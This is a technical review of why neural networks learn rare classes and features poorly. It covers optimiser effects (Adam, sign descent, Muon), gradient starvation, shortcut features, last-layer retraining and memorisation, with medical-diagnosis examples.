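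Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of its gradient's size. Rare words have smaller gradients than common words, but this division largely cancels the difference. Sign descent, a simpler method that researchers often use as a stand-in for Adam, ignores gradient size and moves every weight by the same amount. In Kunstner and colleagues' experiments, it did about as well as Adam on rare classes.

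Kunstner and colleagues also proved the difference for a linear model in which all cases of a class are identical and no two classes share a feature. After training time t, the loss for class k is proportional to 1/(π_k t) under gradient descent, so a class that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on π_k. The proof assumes infinitesimally small steps, and Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that this setting favours sign descent. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) proves a similar separation without assuming infinitesimally small steps. Most of the experiments by Kunstner and colleagues measured the loss on training data, which doesn't establish that a model handles new cases of a rare class well. However, GPT-2 showed a similar pattern on held-out text.

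### Muon and rare associations

Muon, an optimiser from 2024, evens out the steps more than Adam does. It treats the gradient for a layer as a matrix and splits it into independent directions, each with a strength (its singular value). Frequent associations in the data tend to produce strong directions, and rare ones tend to produce weak directions. Muon sets all the strengths to 1 before taking the step.

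*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on invented biographies of 32,768 people. A language model with 160 million parameters learned to answer questions such as where a person was born. The training data contained 196,608 questions about the most frequent person and six about each of the 16,384 rarest. The table gives the share of answers whose first token was correct after 10,000 training steps.

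| Training questions per person | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 42.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 29.4% | 89.0% | 100% |
| 6 | 12.6% | 26.4% | 97.6% |

Adam's deficit is at least partly a delay. For people with 24 questions, its accuracy was 29.8% after 5,000 steps and 89.0% after 10,000. With more steps, it might have learned the rarest people too, but the experiment ended at 10,000. The task also tests whether a model remembers facts from training, which is different from recognising a rare sign in a new patient.

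Most of the benefit came from the parts of the network that researchers believe store facts. Using Muon only for those parts gave 95.4% on the rarest people, compared with 28.6% when it was used only for the parts that decide which words attend to each other. Wang and colleagues also analysed a one-layer model with two levels of frequency. When Muon has learned the best-known fact almost perfectly, it has learned the worst-known fact nearly as well. Under gradient descent, the probability of the right answer for the worst-known fact approaches zero as the number of facts grows. Sign descent, their stand-in for Adam, can behave either way, depending on how the network represents the facts.

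Later work suggests that Muon's advantage extends beyond memorised biographies. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports that Muon did better than Adam and two other optimisers on the rare classes of two photograph collections, where common classes had 20 times as many pictures, and that its lead grew with the imbalance. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) trained small language models on artificial text and compared the curvature of the loss along each optimiser's path, since high curvature limits how large a step can safely be. The curvature was higher for Adam, and the gap grew from 0.63 with balanced data to 1.13 with the most imbalanced. The gap with balanced data suggests that rare classes explain only part of Muon's advantage.

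### What longer training repairs

The early focus on base rates, the initial drop and the slow progress of gradient descent on rare words are mostly delays. Francazi and colleagues find that the influence of imbalance fades as the common class's gradient shrinks, and in the proof by Kunstner and colleagues every class's loss eventually approaches zero. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) describes unequal class sizes as causing a temporary delay while the intercept settles. But a delay can become permanent, because engineers often stop training when the overall score stops improving, and a rare class has little effect on that score.

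A network that eventually fits the rare training cases may still fail to recognise new ones, because repeated passes through the same few cases add no variety. Ismail (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, tracked networks on data sets with different degrees of imbalance. The networks at first learned only the common class. They later overfitted the rare cases, so what they had learned about them did not carry over to test data.

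Adam can also make a model underestimate rare words, even after training has settled. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, traces this error to the same division that helps Adam with rare words. A rare word is absent from most steps, and in those steps the gradient pushes its probability down slightly. When the word does appear, the gradient pushes its probability up strongly, but that large gradient also enters the running average, so Adam divides the upward step by a large number. As the average shrinks again, Adam divides the later downward steps by smaller and smaller numbers. The predicted probability therefore settles below the word's true frequency.

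Kar derives the size of the error for RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, when a word appears at regular intervals. If it appears every N steps, the probability settles at approximately this fraction of the true frequency:

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = N(1 − β₂)

β₂ determines how long the running average lasts, roughly 20 steps at 0.95 and 1,000 steps at 0.999. If a label occurs once in 10,000 cases and each batch holds 100 cases, the label appears about every 100 steps. The model's predicted probability for it then settles at 22% of the true frequency with β₂ = 0.95, and at about 97% with β₂ = 0.999. The learning rate does not affect this result, because it scales the upward and downward steps equally. Ordinary gradient descent does not produce this underestimate.

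In a small language model trained on artificial data, Adam with β₂ = 0.95 typically gave the rarest words about 7% of the probability they should have had. Raising β₂ to 0.999 increased this to about 94%. Gradient descent with momentum matched the true word probabilities better than Adam did at either setting, whereas Adam did better in Kunstner and colleagues' experiments. The difference may be because this problem was small enough for gradient descent to nearly converge.

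When developers train large language models from scratch, Kar expects the error to affect only extremely rare words, because the batches contain millions of tokens. The error could matter more when a hospital adapts an existing model to its own records using small batches and a low β₂. Nobody has measured the effect in a large language model.

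## How does a frequent pattern keep a network from learning a rare one?

Suppose that all 100 patients with disease B have an abnormal blood result that no patient with disease A has, and that 10 of them also have a skin sign that is just as conclusive. A network can classify every training patient correctly from the blood result alone, so training teaches it little about the skin sign. It may then fail on a later patient who has the sign but a normal blood result. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It comes from competition between features of the same class, so it can occur even if both classes are equally common.

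### How the gradient fades

Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer that minimises log loss. Every case of one class carries feature 1, a fraction λ of them also carry feature 2, and no case of the other class carries either. Let a and b be the weights that the network has learned for the two features, and z the output weight that multiplies both. A case with only feature 1 then scores za, and a case with both scores z(a + b). The network turns these scores into probabilities, p₁ and p₁₂, in the same way as logistic regression. If both features have the same size, set to 1 here, the weights grow at these rates:

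growth of a = z[(1 − λ)(1 − p₁) + λ(1 − p₁₂)]

growth of b = zλ(1 − p₁₂)

Each 1 − p is the error on that kind of case. Only cases with feature 2 contribute to b, which is why λ appears in front. Those cases also have feature 1, so their error shrinks as the network learns feature 1, even if it has learned nothing about feature 2. When p₁₂ rises from 50% to 99%, the error falls to a fiftieth of what it was.

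Because p₁₂ is at least as high as p₁, b never grows more than λ times as fast as a. Suppose training stops as soon as the network gives every case of the class a probability of at least c. The theorem then limits the probability for a new case that has only the rare feature:

P(class | feature 2 only) ≤ 1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c)^λ)

| Training stops at | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
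| 99% confidence | 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% confidence | 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

This network gives 50% to a case with neither feature, so at 51% the rare feature has almost no effect, even though it perfectly predicts the class. Longer training helps only a little. If z stays fixed at 1, reaching 99.99% confidence instead of 99% takes about 100 times as long, and for λ = 0.1 it raises the limit from 61% to 72%.

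### Slowness and starvation

A rare feature would be slow to learn even without a competitor, so starvation doesn't explain all of this shortfall. Larsson (2026), in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets*, studied this slowness on its own, using two independent features and squared error. With one new case per step and a learning rate of 1, the expected error in a feature's weight halves in about 2.4 steps if half of the cases have the feature, and in about 70 steps if 1% do. Standardising the features makes the two speeds equal but adds noise to the rare feature's weight. Larsson proved that when roughly one to four cases with the rare feature are expected in training, standardising improves predictions for such cases if the rare feature has by far the larger effect, and worsens them if the common feature does.

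The equations above let us separate the two causes. Again, z is 1, both weights start at zero, and training stops when feature 1 alone gives 99% confidence. With λ = 0.1, the rare feature alone then gives about 60%. If the same 10% of cases carried only the rare feature, it would give about 91%, so competition causes most of the shortfall. With λ = 0.01, the two figures are 51% and 61%, and slowness causes most of the shortfall.

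The term "gradient starvation" sometimes refers to slow learning alone. *TIDE* (2026) uses it this way for rare tokens in language models, which appear in so few batches that they receive about a millionth of the gradient signal that common tokens receive.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs strong assumptions. Cases of the same class must resemble each other and differ from the other class enough for a straight boundary to separate them. At the start of training, the two classes must activate different neurons, and each neuron's output weight must already have the right sign. The proof also assumes that training steps are infinitesimally small and that a feature looks exactly the same in every case that has it. Finally, the common feature's initial weight must be at least 1/λ times the rare one's, which is 100 times if λ is 0.01. Tachet des Combes and colleagues concede that this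 last assumption is partly unfair and prove a version without it, in which the limit is slightly higher if the initial weights are small.

In practice, the most important assumption is that the rare feature never appears without the common one in training. If a few B patients had the skin sign and a normal blood result, the network would keep misclassifying them until it learned the sign or memorised those patients. Until then, their errors would stay large, and so would their effect on the weights. Starvation is therefore mainly a risk for signs that are redundant in the training data but become necessary later. If nothing else in the record points to B, the clue in the 10,000-patient example is not redundant, so this theorem gives no reason to expect a network to miss it.

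### Bright dogs and dark cats

To test the idea on photographs, Tachet des Combes and colleagues altered the brightness of 12,500 cat pictures and 12,500 dog pictures, squeezing the dogs' pixel values into the upper half of the range and the cats' into the lower half. A standard image network learned to classify the altered pictures perfectly, including ones it had not seen in training, but its accuracy on unaltered test pictures was 43.2%, worse than guessing. The researchers trained it with Adam, so the optimiser that helps with rare classes did not prevent this failure.

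The experiment shows that one perfectly predictive feature can keep a network from learning others that would also have worked. It is weaker evidence that frequency is the reason. Tachet des Combes and colleagues argue that whiskers and similar details are far less frequent than the brightness difference, but they did not vary how many pictures had the brightness cue. Brightness is also much easier to detect than the shape of a cat, which alone might explain the result.

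### Starvation without early stopping

The 2018 theorem describes a network at the moment training stops. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) showed that the effect can persist after training has finished. They studied very wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their parameters, and defined features as independent directions in the space of that function. A feature's strength grows with the number of cases that have it and with its size in the input. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2.

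Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs with log loss and a ridge-type penalty on the weights if two features differ in strength and appear in the same cases. If each feature appears only in its own separate cases, the equations for the two features don't interact and starvation doesn't occur. The proof covers two classes and two features that overlap only slightly.

In a small experiment that illustrates this result, the researchers trained a network on points from two interlocking crescents, which a good classifier separates with a curved boundary. When they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to pass between them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, the Adam optimizer, other network designs and the usual methods against overfitting all failed to produce a curved boundary.

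Like shrinkage, starvation can be useful. If new cases have the same dominant feature as the training cases, a network that learned little else has learned fewer coincidental patterns in the training data.

### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy that they call spectral decoupling. It replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's score for each case, before the conversion to a probability:

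loss = log loss + (s/2) × score²

Here s sets the strength of the penalty. With log loss alone, a higher score for the right answer always lowers the loss, so the network can keep lowering it by relying more on the strongest feature. The penalty raises the loss for very high scores. With s = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the network gives the right answer a probability of about 84%. In the equations for very wide networks, the penalty also means that the training of each case no longer depends on which features it shares with other cases.

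In the main test, the network had to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A digit's colour matched its label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, the expected accuracy from shape alone was at most 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colours. On coloured images without digits, its predictions followed the colour as often as the ordinary network's did, but with less confidence, so the shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

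In a second test, a network had to distinguish blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities (the CelebA data set). Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy for the worst-classified group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The combination of hair colour and sex is rare here, but the hair colour itself is common, so the test is about a rare subtype more than a rare feature.

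Both results depended on tuning. The researchers chose the settings for the digits with access to the test data, and for the faces they used a variant with four settings instead of one. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues had similar trouble in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021). They added small blank squares to 25% of the benign and 2.5% of the cancerous images in a prostate tissue dataset, which made the squares a misleading sign of benign tissue. In the test set, every cancerous image had squares and no benign image did.

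| Training | Accuracy | Share of cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty on weights | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| Spectral decoupling, four settings | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary penalty, squares in all training images | 87.5% | 83.2% |

The one-setting version did not help. The other version needed extensive tuning on the test images, and small changes to its settings removed much of the benefit. With a simpler search for settings, Pohjonen and colleagues report gains of up to 9.5 percentage points on prostate and Covid images from other sources, so the method can help with real data. But a hospital that doesn't know which sign its model underuses has no suitable test set for tuning.

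Spectral decoupling can't help in the two-feature example from the 2018 theorem. A linear model with this penalty ends up giving the rare feature no weight, because the common feature alone can bring every case of the class to the same best score. The method can help more when the common feature is sometimes wrong, as the colour of the digits was.

### When frequency matters after training

Features can also lose weight because they are rare when no stronger feature accompanies them. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed this with the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how much a training step on one case changes the network's output for another. They considered a linear network and data that fall into groups, such as waterbirds photographed over water. In the simplest case, the average inputs of the groups point in unrelated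 directions. A network trained with squared error then gives a group's direction a weight of size

πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m is the length of its average input, and V is the variance within groups, averaged over all the data. The table shows the weights for m = 1.

| Variance V | Group with 95% of cases | Group with 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
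| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Frequency has no effect on the final weights when there is no variation inside the groups, but with a lot of variation, the weights are almost proportional to the groups' shares. This is because a weight on a group's direction improves predictions only for that group, while random variation along that direction disturbs predictions for every group. For a small group, the harm soon exceeds the benefit. Multiplying the formula by m gives πm²/(V + πm²), which has the same form as the share of a weight that ridge regression keeps, so variation in the inputs acts like a penalty.

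The formula implies that frequency should matter little for a sign that looks the same in every record, such as a laboratory code, and more for a faint X-ray shadow that varies between patients and resembles harmless shadows in others. Adding data from more patients in the same proportions would not change the weights, because the formula assumes unlimited data.

The network also learns a frequent group faster than a rare one. It learns a group's direction at a rate proportional to V + πm², so with V = 0.1 it learns the 95% group's direction seven times as fast as the 5% group's.

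This analysis also shows a limit of spectral decoupling, which penalises large scores. Earlier researchers had blamed shortcuts on log loss, which keeps pushing for larger margins between the classes, and the penalty restrains that push. But Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights approach those from squared error, which still depend on π whenever V is above zero. They confirmed the role of variance with a small non-linear network and four clusters of points. Enlarging two of the clusters tilted the boundary in their favour only if the points were widely scattered.

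Their tests on larger networks are less conclusive. They used ResNet-18, a common image network, pretrained on a large photograph collection. In the waterbird data, 95% of the training birds appear over their usual background. The trained network showed clear evidence of relying on the background. It recognised 93% of waterbirds over water but only 47% of those over land, and it mistook 24% of landbirds over water for waterbirds.

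The link to the kernel is weaker. Lim and colleagues compared the true labels with "shortcut labels", which count only waterbirds over water as waterbirds. The kernel fitted the shortcut labels slightly better, as the theory predicts. The network's test predictions matched about 83% of the shortcut labels and 82% of the true ones. For the celebrity photographs, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. These gaps are small, and the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's test predictions, so agreement with them is unsurprising.

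Another of their experiments shows that a feature's frequency in the training set doesn't alone determine whether a network relies on it. They trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on data in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. A network that started from random weights relied on colour, but one pretrained on a collection that includes dogs and cats relied more on the animals themselves, even though the frequencies were the same.

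### Frequency and ease of detection

Hermann and colleagues tested how availability competes with predictivity using generated data with two features, a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They made the shortcut more available by enlarging it in the input, by up to 64 times in some experiments. In others, they made the core feature less available by passing it through several random non-linear layers, which the network had to undo. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the available feature, while linear networks were relatively unbiased.

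The same happened with images. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even if the square predicted the class better. With the waterbird pictures, the researchers kept the bird 99% predictive of the class and altered the background. Networks classified more birds correctly against a misleading background when the bird was larger, or when the background had parts removed, no colour or added noise.

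Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for very wide two-layer networks with a common type of non-linear unit. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's size in the input and μ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes. A feature with 90% predictivity has μ = 1.28 and one with 85% has μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its extent.

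They proved that linear networks have no such bias, assuming very little variation within each class. This seems compatible with the finding by Lim and colleagues that linear networks favour common groups, because their formula also gives equal weights when there is no variation within classes.

In these experiments both features were present in every case, so neither was rare. The same is true of an experiment by Shah and colleagues from 2020, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to identify the class. Every network they trained ignored the photograph, and replacing it did not change the answers. A feature can therefore go unused even though all training cases have it. (In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*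 (2026), which reports a similar preference for a few easy image components over many more predictive ones, "frequency" means how fine the visual detail is, not how many images contain it.)

Frequency and availability are easy to confuse because they often have the same effect on learning. In the 2018 analysis, how fast a network learns a class depends on the product of the class's frequency and the size of its input, so a class half as common as another but with an input twice as large takes equally long to learn. Hermann and colleagues criticise the 2021 definition of strength for mixing availability with predictivity, and the definition also mixes in frequency. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because collecting more patients with a tiny fracture makes the sign more common but no easier to see. Cropping the X-rays around the bone makes it easier to see without changing how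 common it is.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to consider both at once. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. Only the second part grows with the number of cases, N, so a more complex but more accurate model becomes worthwhile once

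N > extra bits for the model / bits saved per case

A rare feature saves bits only on the cases that have it. If a fraction q of cases have it and it saves b bits on each, the average saving is qb bits per case. The total saving has to offset the bits needed to describe how to detect the feature, so halving q or doubling the length of that description doubles the number of cases needed.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with misleading colours and small watermarks. They trained networks on data sets of different sizes and recorded the sizes at which the main feature that a network relied on changed. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Increasing the number of different watermarks made each one rarer, so the theory predicted that networks would need more data before they relied on them. The observed changes followed the predictions closely.

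This is more encouraging than the formula by Lim and colleagues, in which more data of the same kind changes nothing. The two results concern different models. A linear network can't become more complex as the data grow, whereas the networks in the digit experiment could learn each watermark separately. The watermark test doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because adding patterns also makes the whole task more complex. Of these experiments, only the one with four clusters of points changed how many cases had a feature while keeping everything else about the feature the same.

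## Is the rare feature never learned, or learned and then outweighed?

A network that ignores a rare feature may never have learned to detect it, or may have memorised the few training cases that contain it without learning what they have in common. It may also detect the feature in its earlier layers but give it so little weight in the last layer that a frequent pattern determines the output. If the network already detects the feature, engineers can refit the last layer in minutes with a few hundred cases, whereas a network that can't detect it needs more examples of it.

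The table shows what each explanation predicts for cases where only the rare feature points to the right answer. A real network may show a mixture.

| | Never learned | Outweighed | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | Right |
| New cases | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | Right only if they closely resemble a training case |
| New cases after refitting the last layer on balanced data | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |

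### Learned perfectly but represented weakly

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) varied how often a feature occurs while keeping its role the same. They trained small networks to predict four properties of lists of zeros and ones. Two were easy (the value of one entry) and two were hard (whether the sum of four entries is odd). One property of each kind was present in 50% of the lists and the other in 10%. The properties were independent and each had its own output, so the networks could not use a frequent property to predict a rare one.

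The networks reported all four properties perfectly on new lists, so a prevalence of 10% did not prevent learning. But the rarer property of each kind explained less of the variance in the network's activity just before the output. To measure this, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activity from the feature alone. For a feature that is either present or absent, the best linear prediction is the average activity with the feature or the average without it. The share of variance explained is then

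R² = p(1 − p)d² / V

where p is the feature's prevalence, d is the distance between the two averages and V is the total variance of the activity. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a feature in half of the cases and 0.09 for one in a tenth of them. So even if both features shifted the activity equally far, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance. The test lists had the same prevalences as the training lists, so part of the gap is simple arithmetic. Test lists with every property at 50% would show how much of it came from learning.

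The order of learning probably contributes. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a common feature affects more training updates, so the network learns it earlier. In their experiments, features learned earlier tended to explain more variance, and training a network on a hard property before an easy one narrowed the gap between the two.

A network can still rely on a feature with a low R², because a small shift in activity can decide the answer if the last layer gives it a large weight. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, describes a network that computed an easy and a hard feature equally well, although the easy one explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. In the 2024 experiments, shifting the activity along one feature's direction changed the network's answers about that feature but not the other, and a smaller shift was enough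 for the hard feature. This is a problem for explanation tools that look for the largest patterns of activity.

When someone reuses a network, the features it represents weakly can have little influence on the new model's decisions. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activity of already trained networks, using a label that an easy feature and a hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A model that a hospital adapts from an existing one might likewise make little use of a weakly represented clinical sign, though this experiment varied the features' difficulty, not their prevalence.

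### Refitting the last layer

The best-known evidence that networks learn features and then outweigh them comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has five steps:

1. Train the network in the usual way on all the training data.
2. Sort cases that the network has not seen into groups by label and shortcut, such as waterbirds over land. Keep the whole of the smallest group and draw equally many cases at random from each of the others.
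3. Run these cases through the network, record the activity just before the last layer, and standardise it.
4. Discard the last layer and fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the recorded activity.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the weights.

The earlier layers don't change, so the new last layer can only use what the network already computes. The table shows accuracy before and after refitting, both on average and for the group with the lowest accuracy. The shortcut in the sentence pairs is that words such as "never" often signal a contradiction, and in the online comments it is that mentions of demographic groups often go with toxicity.

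| Task | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic online comments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Refitting for the waterbirds used only about 500 pictures. Two other results also suggest that the background had outweighed the bird. A network trained on the usual pictures classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly, but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain grey. The network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

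### Limits of the evidence

The decisive feature in these tests was common, and only combinations such as blond men were rare. The results therefore show how one common feature outweighs another. They don't establish that a network learns a sign found in one patient in a thousand.

Pretraining on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also helped the waterbird network. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights, refitting raised the worst group's accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. When they refitted the last layer of the ImageNet network without first training the network on the waterbird data, that accuracy reached 88.7%. The network had therefore learned most of what the last layer needed before it trained on the imbalanced data. Pretraining mattered less for hair colour, where refitting a network that started from random weights still raised the figure from 39.8% to 85.0%.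 Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the small size of the waterbird data set, which has about 4,800 training pictures.

Refitting also needs data in which the shortcut fails more often than it did in training. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, separately varied the balance of the training and refitting data. Refitting clearly helped only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when they were less balanced. A refitted network did about as well as one trained from the start on data with the same balance as the refitting data. This supports the idea that imbalance mostly affects the last layer, at least for pretrained networks and for rare groups no smaller than a twentieth of the common ones.

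*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports a less favourable result on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. For refitting and testing, the researchers pasted patches into some of the malignant images.

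| Accuracy | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Much of the gain for malignant lesions without a patch probably comes from a shift in the decision threshold. Malignant lesions made up 12% of the training images but half of the refitting images, which would make the network more likely to answer "malignant". After refitting, it misclassified more of the benign lesions without a patch, and the mean of the malignant and benign accuracies for lesions without a patch rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The 98.6% accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch is also suspicious, since a patch should not make a malignant lesion easier to recognise. Perhaps the new last layer learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones.

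Le and colleagues also found neurons that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't. Refitting the last layer can't separate the two features in such a neuron, because it can only raise or lower the weight of the neuron as a whole.

### Does this contradict gradient starvation?

The starvation theorem concerns a rare feature that always appears together with a common one. Kirichenko and colleagues tested nearly this case with Shah and colleagues' images, which are half digit and half vehicle. They added two versions, one replacing the vehicle with clothes and the other with a second digit. They trained the networks from random weights, so earlier training could not help.

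When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks followed the first digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. The researchers then fitted a new last layer to recognise the other half, which showed a second digit, clothes or vehicles. As a control, they did the same with networks trained only on the first digit, which reached 92.5% for the second digit, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. Networks trained on the full images clearly beat the control only for the second digit, where they reached 99%. For clothes and vehicles, there is no sign that they had learned the other half at all, which fits starvation. When the halves disagreed in 1% of training images, the networks beat the control in all three versions.

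Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from such exceptions, which the standard benchmarks contain but the theorem rules out. The second digit is harder to reconcile with starvation, because the networks learned it even though the training data had no exceptions. But the theorem limits how strongly a network responds to the rare feature, and a new last layer can amplify a weak response if there is little noise.

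Refitting the last layer would not help in the network the theorem describes. A single output weight, z, multiplies both features, so changing it leaves their ratio the same, as with the mixed neurons in the skin lesion network. Larger networks usually spread features over many neurons, which gives a new last layer more weights to adjust.

### Why memorising a single case can help

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a network has memorised the label of a training case as

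P(right about the case, trained with it) − P(right about the case, trained without it)

A value near 1 means that the network could not have predicted the label from the rest of the data. Feldman argues that fitting such labels can reduce errors on new cases when the data contain many rare subtypes, although statisticians usually regard it as harmful. If only one of n training cases belongs to a subtype that makes up about 1/n of the population, memorizing its label can make the model right about that share of new cases. If the case is an oddity that will hardly ever recur, memorizing it does almost no harm. The two can't be told apart from a single example, so the best policy is to memorize both. This can include memorizing mislabelled cases, as long as the recorded label is the one most likely to be right.

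Feldman turns this argument into a lower bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of one-off cases the model gets wrong

Here a one-off case is the only training case of its subtype, and τ is the average population share of such subtypes. Feldman's example has n = 50,000 training cases and 50,000 possible subtypes, with subtype frequencies that follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the training cases are one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

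The theory assumes that the other data provide little information about a rare subtype's label and that learning one member of the subtype helps with its other members. Other researchers have since proved a similar result using information theory, but according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical data sets.

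Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real photographs. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the pictures, and compared the networks that had seen a given picture with those that had not. They did this because leaving out one picture at a time would have required millions of training runs. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which memorising a training picture substantially improved accuracy on a particular test picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered accuracy on the matching test pictures from 72.1% to 45.4%. Of the 888 test pictures involved, 774 depended on a single training picture.

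These results support the theory, but the benefit was narrow. The strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and in most of the other pairs the two pictures looked very similar. The networks had memorised 18,099 training pictures by the same measure, and most of these had no detectable effect on any one test picture.

Feldman's argument also implies that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy most on rare subtypes. Compressing a model limits memorisation, and so does training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record. A hospital that uses either method should test its model separately on rare subtypes.

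### When a memorised case becomes a learned feature

A network can memorise a training patient without learning the sign that settled the diagnosis. Suppose only one training patient has a certain skin sign. The network can fit that patient using the sign, the background of the photograph or an unusual combination of common findings. If it relies on the background or the combination, it may correctly classify a very similar patient but miss one who shares only the sign.

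Sometimes, though, a model can learn a rare feature from a single case. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, analysed a linear model in which each case combines a few features. If a case has one feature that occurs nowhere else, and the model has already learned the weights of the others, subtracting their contributions leaves the new feature's weight plus random noise. The expected squared error is therefore about σ², as for least squares with one carrier. The model can then use the weight in combinations that never appeared in training. If a case has two features that occur nowhere else, the model can't separate their contributions.

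Whether neural networks could handle new combinations of rare features depended on their design. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to add up the values of three images, some of which showed characters that appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each image separately could handle new combinations of two such characters. Networks that took all three images as one input did much worse, as did networks with a penalty on the weights strong enough to prevent memorisation. Most medical image models probably resemble the single-input design, because an X-ray isn't already divided into separate findings.

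### Finding the cause in a particular model

An engineer can test for memorisation by comparing the network's accuracy on training cases and new cases, using only cases in which the frequent pattern points to the wrong answer. If the network gets the training cases right and the new ones wrong, it has probably memorised the training cases. A more direct test, which follows Feldman's definition, is to retrain the network without some of those training cases and check whether it still gets them right.

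Refitting the last layer can show whether a network never learned a feature or learned it and then outweighed it, but only if the refitting examples are new to the network. In the hair colour task, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 80.7% accuracy on the worst group when they refitted with training pictures and 88.3% with new ones. When they left blond men out of the original training and used those pictures only for refitting, accuracy was 89.0%. Training pictures probably work less well because memorised ones are already easy for the last layer to classify. Feldman and Zhang found support for this when they kept the earlier layers of a fully trained network and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. By their measure, only 38 pictures then counted as memorised, instead of 18,099, which means that most of the memorisation had happened in the earlier layers.

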